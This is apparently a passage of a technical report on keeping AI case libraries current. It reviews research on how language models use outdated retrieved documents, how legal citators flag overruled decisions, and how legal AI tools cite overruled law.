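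The last column matters because some grounds support a decision only in combination. If the reviewer had thought that neither ground was enough alone, the revision would have removed a necessary part of the justification, and reviewers would have to decide the case again before anyone relied on it.

De Martim's *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) handles legislation in a similar way. In 2000, an amendment added housing to the social rights listed in Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution. The design ends the old version of that passage and creates a new one, while unaffected articles keep their existing versions. It also stores the amendment as a separate record linked to both versions, so a user can see what changed and why. Dating each ground of a case separately would likewise let a library update one ground and leave the others unchanged. This fits the latest version of Di Florio and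 colleagues' rule, which also treats each issue separately.

The link between a revision and an old case also has to describe the change precisely. Documents that define internet standards can carry the tag "Updates" to link them to older ones. Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2026), in *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, report that people use the tag for several purposes, which causes confusion about its meaning. The US tax authority, the IRS, uses more specific terms in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2014). A new ruling "modifies" an old one if it changes the old ruling's substance and "clarifies" it if it only clears up confusing language. An "obsoleted" ruling no longer determines future transactions, and a "distinguished" one differs from the new ruling in some essential way. A case library could use similar terms and name the ground that each one affects.

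Splitting decisions into grounds takes effort, and old records may give only one vague reason or none. De Martim concedes that it is difficult to extract each change reliably from the text of legislation. A revision may also contradict a ground without mentioning it. When a new law only implies a change, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that the system rely on an authoritative decision or refer the question to a person. A case library could do the same and mark the ground as doubtful until someone with authority over the policy rules on it.

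## What models do with documents that no longer apply

An expired case can still reach the prompt if nobody has entered its end date, and the outcome then depends on how the model treats it. A model that already knows the right answer might ignore the case. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often such models fail to ignore outdated documents. Poisoning here means that a model answers a question correctly by itself but incorrectly after reading an outdated document. The document is genuine and was correct when it was written.

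### How often an old document overturns a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 *knowledge reversals*, questions whose official answer had changed. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. Each item has a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents are very short. In the simplest version, the prompt contains one line with the year and the recommended approach, followed by the question.

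The poisoning rate is

P = (questions answered correctly alone but not with the outdated document) / (questions answered correctly alone).

The rate excludes questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval, so it measures the harm done by retrieval rather than gaps in the model's own knowledge. Answers too vague to classify count as poisoned.

On the medical questions, with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters lost 30 percent of its correct answers, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion lost 37 percent. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

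Labels can have a similar effect. Without the instruction, calling the outdated document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 percent, but Llama's only from 30 to 34 percent. The label made no clear difference when the prompt contained the instruction.

A designer has a good reason to tell a model to follow its documents, since past cases can't make decisions consistent if the model ignores them. When given this instruction and a current document, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, and they corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong without the document. But they also used expired documents.

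Law and platform policy are the subjects closest to a case library. These are the poisoning rates when the prompt told models to follow the document:

| Model | Law | Platform policy | Software | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 54% | 35% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61% | 41% | 25% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 42% | 29% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | 41% | 17% | 91% |

With the neutral prompt, the smaller Qwen model lost 44 percent of its correct answers in law and 41 percent in platform policy. The smaller Llama model lost 17 and 15 percent. The instruction made little difference to Llama's loss rate in law but nearly tripled it in platform policy. Each figure is based on only 37 to 60 questions. The policy figures are also less certain than the law figures, because the automatic grader agreed with human graders on 84 percent of a sample of policy answers, compared with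 96 percent in law.

Neither larger nor more knowledgeable models were reliably safer. Without a document, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions in every subject correctly. When given an outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

These rates don't apply directly to past cases, because a one-line recommendation answers the question outright, whereas a case gives facts and a decision that the model must judge relevant or not. A written policy might also limit the effect of an expired case, since Yao and colleagues found that past decisions mattered mainly in close calls when the policy was in the prompt. An expired case may therefore do less damage than these figures suggest when the current policy is explicit, and more when the policy leaves the matter to discretion.

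### Doubting a document and following it anyway

A company might try to catch expired documents by asking the model whether each one still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave the two smaller models the current and the outdated recommendation for each medical question, in separate prompts with the relevant dates. The models had to label each recommendation current, superseded or uncertain.

Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded. The researchers then took 53 questions that Llama had answered correctly on its own, added the outdated document to the prompt and instructed Llama to follow it. Llama failed on 35 of these questions, giving exactly the superseded answer on 32. Qwen was usually uncertain about outdated recommendations, but it still failed on 36 of the 49 questions for which it had expressed that doubt.

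Llama's perfect score probably overstates how well it identifies superseded documents, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations superseded. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the model didn't have its labels when it answered. If a company uses a model to check documents, software should act on the result, for instance by removing the document or sending the case to a person, because the check alone won't keep a superseded document from affecting the answer.

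### Changing only the date of the question

In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might react to a document's content rather than its age. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They presented each old document twice, with the question dated once before that point and once after it, and kept the question's wording and the two possible answers the same.

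Their second measure is the *applicability gap*,

G = R(valid) − R(expired),

where R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. A model that relies on the document while it is valid and drops it afterwards scores 1. A model that pays no attention to the date scores 0. If a model gave the old answer 48 times out of 50 before the change and 42 times after it, its gap would be 0.12.

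In one version of the test, the prompt contained only the date of the document and the date of the question. In the other two, it also stated when the document had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
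| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates only, the large Qwen model switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 items, and the large Llama model on 7. With a stated end date, Qwen switched on all 50 in both the sentence and table formats. Llama switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

The dates-only result is less surprising than it looks, because a document from 2015 and a question from 2025 don't show whether anything changed in between. A model can tell whether something did only if it learned about the change in training, and it can't have learned about a company's internal policy revision there. If the January refusal to the adult tenant appears in a prompt dated 15 June, neither date shows that the policy changed on 1 March.

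When an old case states its end date, the model has the fact it was missing and only has to compare two dates. A filter on validity dates can make that comparison without a model, so stating the end date is most useful when an old case has to be in the prompt, such as when a user complains about a past refusal. Even then, a company that runs a small model can't rely on the stated date, because both small models kept giving the old answer to many questions asked after it.

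Ahmed and colleagues also ran the two large models on the prompt in which the document had expired, but replaced each model's internal activity at the question's date with activity from the prompt in which the document was still valid. The model's preference shifted back to the old answer. The same replacement around the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

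The swing was almost exactly as large as the one produced by changing the date in the text, as expected, because replacing the activity at the first layer is nearly the same as rewriting the date. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number exceeded a threshold. This result is more informative because it fits the idea that the models were making a simple comparison. The test used at most 20 items per model, all chosen because the model already handled them correctly.

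### When the current version is in the prompt too

Dates are much more useful when a search returns the current document along with the old one, as it often will. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. In one set-up, the model read five statements, nearly always including both current and outdated ones about the same fact. Without dates, Qwen2.5 14B answered 33 percent of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 68 percent. When each statement included its year, they scored 98 and 96 percent respectively.

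This is consistent with the experiment with 50 fixed documents. In Murshed's test, the latest statement about a fact was always the right one, so a model could succeed by choosing the latest year. The models in the 50-document experiment had no newer document to choose. A document's date can't show that it has expired when its replacement is missing from the prompt.

The latest document can still be the wrong one to use, as it is for the adult tenant when the newest case concerns a 17-year-old. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with 144 questions about changing facts. Some of the misleading documents were recent but answered a slightly different question, such as who held the US record when the question was about the world record.

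| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right evidence | 71% | 70% |
| With outdated documents | 65% | 64% |
| With outdated documents and near misses | 56% | 62% |
| With false and redated documents as well | 43% | 43% |

The amount of misleading text was about the same in the last three rows. Outdated documents alone lowered each model's score by about 6 points, far less than in the poisoning test, where the current document was missing. Near misses lowered it by another 9 points for GPT-5.4-mini but only 2 for Qwen. The redated documents were old pages with a new publication date and unchanged claims. Hu and colleagues added them together with invented claims, so the last row doesn't show how much harm the new dates did by themselves.

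GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also allowed to search the web. GPT-5.4 did best, with 70 percent of its answers correct. The largest share of the two models' failures came after the search had found the necessary evidence, mostly because other documents misled the model.

A model may still use outdated information after being told which version takes priority. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) gave models four numbered statements and explained that higher numbers replace lower ones about the same fact. Qwen2.5 7B and the newer Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the current statement came with three unrelated ones. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 45 percent and Qwen3's to 88 percent. All 50 resulting errors repeated the obsolete information.

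The facts in this test were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. In one example, the current statement was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the obsolete one was that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote it, which is true. So when models gave the obsolete answer, they may have been relying on their training as much as on the old statement. A company whose new policy departs from common practice could face the same problem.

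Retrieving more documents can also lower accuracy. When Poikarayil and colleagues allowed eight times as much retrieved text, accuracy fell from 45 to 32 percent, although the current statement was always included. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with company documents in which only the date showed that information was outdated. Qwen3.5 9B answered 18 percent of the questions correctly with five documents and 11 percent with ten. The document sets also contained false and irrelevant documents, so outdated ones explain only part of that drop. A method that gave more weight to documents likely to contain the answer raised the two scores to 21 and 13 percent.

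Retrieving more cases can therefore help a system that takes a vote among them, because the extra cases can cancel out a few bad ones. But a model that reads the cases may be misled by one bad case among many good ones, and each extra case is another chance to include one.

### Ranking newer documents higher

To favour newer documents in the search, Ahmed and colleagues used a *re-ranker*, a program that reorders the search results before the model reads them. It scores each document by

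score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one document replacing another, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones.

| Subject and model | Poisoning with similarity only | With the re-ranker and correct dates |
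|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The improvement ranged from 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four results were statistically significant. But the models still lost more than half of their correct answers. One reason may be that the recency term helps little when a document is only slightly newer. In a collection spanning 25 years, a document one year newer gains only 0.02, which a small difference in wording can cancel out.

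Without dates, the re-ranker made no significant difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone. A library that dates every imported case by when it was imported could create this problem, because its oldest cases might then appear to be its newest.

Reordering also leaves the old documents in the prompt. In Murshed's test, a re-ranker that used dates ranked a current statement first for 93 percent of questions, up from 46 percent. Yet when the prompt didn't show the dates, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 56 to 33 percent, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61 to 68 percent. Reversing the order of the statements turned Qwen's 23-point loss into a 14-point gain. When the memory system kept only the latest version of each fact, both models scored about 98 percent.

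### Irrelevant dates

A case record can contain several dates, and a model may use the wrong one. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page. Each version carried its edit date and the date a program collected it. The collection date should not affect the answer, because a program can collect an old version at any time.

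One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins. In one prompt, the newer version had a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July. Another prompt was identical except that those two dates were swapped.

Across 595 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77 to 28 percent. On a separate set of 128 pages, the loss was just as large when the prompt told the models not to choose by collection date. The effect was strong only when the collection dates were close to the date in the question, and when they were months away, the largest loss was about 6 points.

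Two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did far better. On the same 128 pages, the swap lowered their scores by 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Reasoning before answering may partly explain this, since it reduced Qwen3.5 35B's loss from 30 to 11 points. But Nemotron 3 Nano also reasoned and still lost 52 points.

This is the best evidence that newer systems handle conflicting versions better. It doesn't show whether they would avoid relying on an outdated document that appears alone, because the newer version was always in the prompt. The newest model that Ahmed and colleagues tested with only the outdated document is GPT-5.5, and they ran the experiment with 50 fixed documents only on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

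The easiest precaution for a case library is to leave out of the prompt any date that doesn't affect the decision. For instance, the date when someone entered a case's end date can stay in the database for auditors.

### When the record of validity has gaps

Models that follow a stated end date may also follow an incorrect record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four models could tell when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the title, date and summary of both standards. When they also had a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

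Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | No record | Faulty record | Faulty record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

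Every model did better with no record than with a faulty one. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" barely helped. The warning worked for three of the four models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record. The warning apparently made the models ignore the record when they should have weighed it against the documents.

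Another change let the models flag conflicts between the record and the documents. Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other models rarely or never did. A company could add the option to its output format with almost no effort and send the flagged cases to a person.

An empty end-date field in a case library is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that a reviewer has confirmed the case still applies, or that nobody has checked. A library could record the date of the last check and show "not checked since the March revision" instead of "in force".

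The models seem to have inferred many replacements from how similar the two standards were. GPT-5.5 caught all 33 outdated citations in which the old and new titles were nearly the same, and 13 of the 15 in which they differed. Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15. When the models had no record, every updated standard they wrongly flagged also had nearly the same title as the newer one. With past cases, the same kind of inference could lead a model to treat the May refusal to the 17-year-old as a replacement for the April answer to the adult, because the questions are so similar and the refusal is later.

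Many changes don't name what they replace. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios in which something in a user's life had changed to test assistants that store information about their users. The models had trouble recognising when one change made other stored information out of date, and often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question. The people who write a policy revision are therefore better placed to identify the decisions it affects than a model that reads those decisions one at a time.

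Marking a fact as outdated helps only if the search uses the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. A model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly with that search, and 89 percent when the search put valid facts first.

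## Finding and flagging overruled court decisions

American lawyers have marked overruled decisions since the early nineteenth century. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) traces the idea to the judge Joseph Story, who proposed adding letters to a table of cases, such as O for overruled and D for doubted. The two leading citators today are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw research service. Both flag overruled decisions, since the text of a decision doesn't show that it was later overruled.

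### What the flags mean

Both citators put a coloured symbol on a decision to show how later courts have treated it. The table draws on Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* and a guide from LexisNexis.

| What later courts did | KeyCite | Shepard's |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed or overruled the decision | Red flag | Red signal |
| Overruled part of it | Red-striped flag | Red signal |
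| Questioned whether it is still valid | Yellow flag | Orange signal |
| Criticised or distinguished it | Yellow flag | Yellow signal |
| Only followed, explained or cited it | No flag | Green or blue signal |

A yellow flag may mean only that a later court distinguished the decision, which leaves it in force. A library that hid every flagged case would lose good precedents. For instance, the refusal to the 17-year-old tenant would disappear as soon as a reviewer distinguished it in an adult's case.

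Both services put a phrase such as "Overruled by" next to the symbol, followed by the name of the later decision and a link. Shepard's uses "overruled by" when the later court expressly rejected the earlier decision and "abrogated by" when it did so implicitly. The formal rule of Di Florio and colleagues treats both as overruling.

The overruling decision can also lose its authority. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* includes the label "abrogated by questionable precedent" for cases in which a later event has cast doubt on the abrogating decision. This label has a neutral blue signal instead of a red one, so the older decision no longer appears invalid.

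LexisNexis says that lawyers on its staff choose the phrases under strict guidelines. It is less clear who chooses KeyCite's. Kirschenfeld cites an earlier study that assumed software probably did but could not verify this. KeyCite also published no definitions of its phrases at the time, and Kirschenfeld counted 57 different phrases on 227 yellow-flagged decisions.

### When only one point is wrong

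A court often settles several points of law in one decision, and a later court may reject only one of them. A solid red flag in KeyCite means that at least one point is no longer good law. Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?*, a guide for law students, warns against dismissing a red-flagged case, because its other points may still be valid. It advises students to check which headnotes (short summaries of each point of law) the later courts discussed.

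KeyCite has since added a red-striped flag for partly overruled decisions, with a link to the passage stating the overruled point. In Legal Current's *Westlaw Precision*, a Thomson Reuters product manager says lawyers can now rely on the rest of such a decision "without the stigma of a solid red flag". Shepard's still gives a partly overruled decision the same red signal as a wholly overruled one and adds "in part" to the accompanying phrase. But LexisNexis' *Shepard’s® Citations Service* also describes signals on individual headnotes, which show how courts have treated each point.

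Signals on headnotes would let an AI system drop the overruled point of a decision and keep the rest, as separate end dates for each ground would.

### How often citators get it wrong

The law librarian Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and a third citator, Bloomberg's BCite, in a study reviewed by LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019). He examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one citator reported that the later decision had treated the earlier one negatively. All three reported negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent, and agreed on the kind of treatment in about 11 percent.

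Hellyer then read the opinions to see which citator was right. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The US Supreme Court had later overruled four of the decisions. Every citator mislabelled at least one of these, and one citator mislabelled three. Some of these mistakes led to errors in the labels of other decisions.

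The citators had more trouble interpreting later decisions than finding them. If a citator lists an overruled decision as merely "distinguished by" the case that overruled it, a lawyer has a link to that case, but the label makes it seem less important to read.

These figures make the citators look less consistent than they are in everyday use, because Hellyer left out pairs in which all three found nothing negative. For the same reason, the study could not count overrulings that all three missed. The sample was also narrow. It started from 73 decisions that one federal appeals court published in January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, a page from a competing company.

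Kirschenfeld's smaller study found similar problems. Shepard's and KeyCite listed the same later decision as the most damaging one for only 31 of 116 decisions with a yellow flag, and their descriptions of its effect differed for 17 of those 31. Kirschenfeld read the opinions and judged Shepard's description accurate in 11 of the 17 and KeyCite's in nine. For the state-court case *Reed v. Reed*, Shepard's correctly reported that a later court had overruled part of the decision. KeyCite reported only that a court had "declined to follow" it and showed no flag.

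Missing flags matter because most decisions have no flag, and lawyers often have to take that as a sign that the decision is still good law. In June 2026, LexisNexis compared Shepard's and KeyCite on 1,000 cases and found that 77.3 percent had no KeyCite flag, 20.3 percent had a yellow one and 2.4 percent had a red one. The comparison promotes Shepard's and doesn't test whether either service is right.

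### Can a model find the overruled case?

Citators make most of their errors when interpreting opinions, so a language model might help. According to *Validate Your Authority* (2026), researchers have been trying to automate this work since at least 2010.

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes an easy version of this task. The model reads a short excerpt from an opinion and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. The model doesn't have to find the relevant excerpt or name the overruled decision. The test came from earlier research on BERT, a much smaller kind of language model.

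Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the whole opinion instead. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had expressly overruled the earlier case. The median opinion was 17,607 words long and the longest 116,455, including any concurrences and dissents. Each model had three tasks:

1. Name every case that the opinion overruled.
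2. Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, with "true", "false" or "unknown" as the possible answers. The right answer was always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer was always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.

The models dated from mid-2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
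|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Even the best models missed more than a quarter of the overrulings in the first task, although every opinion stated them expressly and the question made clear that there was something to find. Some answers marked wrong were partly right. In *Payne v. Tennessee*, the Court overruled two cases, and a model that named only one of them got no credit. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule.

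Some models also named cases that did not appear in the opinion. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided 11 years after *Garland*. Simple software could catch this kind of mistake by checking that the named case appears in the opinion and is older than it. That check would miss another wrong answer to the same question, *Rogers v. Peck*, a 1905 case that *Garland* cited.

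On the second task, which supplied the names of both cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 100 overrulings, although it correctly named the overruled case for 173 opinions when asked to identify it. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. Gemini's definite answers were right 100 times out of 105, compared with 178 out of 233 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's mistakes could be worse for a company than Gemini's, because a person can look into Gemini's "unknown" answers, while GPT-5's confident "false" answers leave overruled cases unmarked. But a person would have had to look into more than half of the cases that Gemini checked. Asking Gemini the open question would have been more useful, since it could evidently find many of the overrulings that it did not confirm.

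The perfect scores on the third task are less impressive because the prompt included the year of each case. The models only had to identify which case came first, which a database can also do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on simple logic about dates and did not need to understand the opinions.

### Older opinions and false alarms

GPT-5 did much worse on older opinions. It named every overruled case in 82 percent of the opinions published since 1954, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less, from 75 to 72 to 65 percent. The oldest group contained only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini 11. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained less of the older legal language and citation style.

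The decisions in a company's library are recent and usually much shorter than Supreme Court opinions, so a model might do better on them. But reviewers may be less clear than the Supreme Court about which earlier decision they are rejecting. Zhang and colleagues included only express overrulings, not cases that the Court had merely distinguished, limited or discredited.

This choice also means that the test can't measure ordinary false alarms. A program that answered "true" every time would have scored 100 percent on the second task. No question asked whether an opinion had overruled an earlier case that it only criticised or distinguished. Treating such a case as overruled would hide a valid precedent. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) did include cases that no court had overruled, but it tested models' memory of a case without giving them the opinion.

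False alarms are a problem for Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit that is building a free citator with language models. In tests published in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90 percent and an F1 score above 0.80. With recall of exactly 90 percent and an F1 score of exactly 0.80, only 72 percent of its warnings would have been correct. The project reasonably put recall first, because a missed overruling can do more harm than an unnecessary warning. But if software removes every flagged case from a library, a false warning deletes a good precedent without anyone noticing, so a person should check the warnings first.

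In September 2025, Free Law Project described how its human annotators classify negative treatment. They record how severe it is and whether it came from a later stage of the same lawsuit or from a different case. Recording whether it came from the same lawsuit is also useful outside the courts, because an appeals panel that changes the outcome for one user hasn't necessarily told reviewers to stop following the original reasoning. Free Law Project's citator was still in development in November 2025, according to Whiston (2025).

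*Validate Your Authority* tests models on a broader task than Zhang and colleagues did. The models must classify how a later case treated an earlier one, including whether the court overruled, criticised or distinguished it. This is closer to what a citator does, and to the interpretation that Hellyer found the commercial services got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. A company planning to use a newer model should test it on its own decisions, including many that reject no earlier decision.

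### How AI research tools present overruled law as valid

Legal research companies already have citators, which could help their AI tools avoid overruled decisions. Magesh and colleagues tested whether the tools do so in spring 2024 and published their final study in 2025. They put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong.

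An answer counted as an error if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The error rate was about 17 percent for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33 percent for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it didn't fully answer 62 percent of the questions. All three had lower error rates than GPT-4 without a search tool.

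Only some of these errors involved overruled decisions. Magesh and colleagues counted those under "inapplicable authority", which also includes sources from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38 percent of the errors by Lexis+ AI, 23 percent by the Westlaw tool and 34 percent by Ask Practical Law AI. This is roughly 6 to 8 percent of all answers for each product. The questions were deliberately difficult and often concerned changes in the law, so the rate in everyday use may be lower.

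In one example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about police searches of cars. It explained that if a driver can't produce identification, officers may search the places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The rule came from *Arturo D.*, a California case. The tool cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

This can happen because a court that rejects a rule must first explain it. Suppose the search system had split *Lopez* into passages, with an early one summarising *Arturo D.* and another, many pages later, overruling it. A question about searching for a driver's wallet resembles the summary much more than the later discussion of why the court should abandon the rule. If the model receives only the summary, it can repeat the summary accurately, cite a real and valid case, and still get the law wrong.

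Filtering out flagged decisions would not help, because *Lopez* is good law and there is no reason to flag it. A filter also would not have helped when Lexis+ AI answered an abortion question with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The tool had cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overruled, and relied on that decision's description of *Casey*.

An overruled rule can therefore enter an answer through several kinds of decision:

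| What the search finds | Example | Is there a flag to filter on? |
|---|---|---|
| The overruled decision | A Missouri case on the powers of courts of equity | Yes |
| The decision that overruled it | *Lopez*, describing *Arturo D.* | No |
| Another decision that relied on or described the old rule | *Reynolds*, describing *Casey* | Only if the citator tracks such links |

Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tools had retrieved but not which passages the model had received, so they could not establish where each error arose. Some errors may have had causes other than missing passages. Ask Practical Law AI gave the old *Casey* standard as current law and cited three articles that all discussed the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

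### Hiding the citation but keeping the claim

The Missouri case shows how a flag can make an error harder to catch. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research correctly explained when a court of equity may also decide ordinary legal questions, but then added an exception without citing a source. The exception's wording came from a Missouri decision listed in the search results below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point.

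Magesh and colleagues saw this happen many times. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the flag removed the citation but not the claim that depended on it. A lawyer reading the answer would have seen no link or warning, although the system had the information to give a warning.

The same tool also produced a false statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. A state court has no power to do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited the case. Software with a record of which courts can overrule which others could have rejected the statement automatically.

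### Newer products and missing evaluations

Both companies have replaced or updated these products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released its newer version of CoCounsel that August, after the Stanford tests. Both companies disputed the study's findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown a lower error rate, but it did not publish them.

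Independent evidence about the newer products is scarce. Vaquill, which sells a competing product, found no independent retest commissioned by Westlaw or Lexis. It also reports that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. Vaquill has an interest in pointing this out, but LLRX also quotes a legal technology blog that complains about the lack of public, independent tests.

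In April 2026, a federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* criticised a lawyer for a brief that his office had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Real citations therefore don't guarantee an accurate account of the law, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. The Stanford error rates are old, but no public independent figures have replaced them.

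### What a case library should copy

Suppose the April answer to the adult tenant had two parts. The assistant explained the rules on deposits, and then drafted a letter threatening the landlord with legal action. In May, the company's appeals panel decides that the explanation was fine but the letter went beyond general information. The library could add this to the April record:

| Field | Entry |
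|---|---|
| Status | Overruled in part |
| Overruled by | Appeals panel decision of 20 May |
| Point no longer valid | The assistant may draft a letter threatening legal action |
| Point still valid | The assistant may explain the rules on deposits to an adult |
| Later decisions to review | Two answers from early May that cite the April case |

The second field names the panel's decision, as citators do, so that anyone who doubts the flag can check it against the decision. The next two fields specify that the flag covers only the letter, so the explanation remains a precedent for answering the next adult tenant.

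The last field copies KeyCite's Overruling Risk icon. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a case that relies on an older one for a point of law. If a third case overrules the older one, the first case still has no overruling on its record, so KeyCite uses the icon to warn lawyers that the point it relied on is no longer good law. A library should treat the warning as a reason to review the two answers, not as proof that they are wrong, because they may have cited the April case only for its explanation of deposits.

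The panel's own decision could also mislead the model, because it probably quotes the letter to explain what was wrong with it. When a user later asks for a letter to her landlord, the search may find that quotation and pass it to the model as part of a valid decision by the company's highest authority. This is the same problem as in *Lopez*. The library can prevent it by labelling the quotation "rejected by this decision" and by always sending the model the panel's conclusion along with any passage from its reasoning.

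These labels have to reach the model before it writes. Software that checks citations afterwards can remove a bad source but not the idea the model took from it. The user should see the label too, because a model may ignore it, as the smaller models often did when a document included its own end date. If the check finds that a finished answer relied on an overruled source, the system should rewrite the answer or send it to a person rather than just delete the citation.

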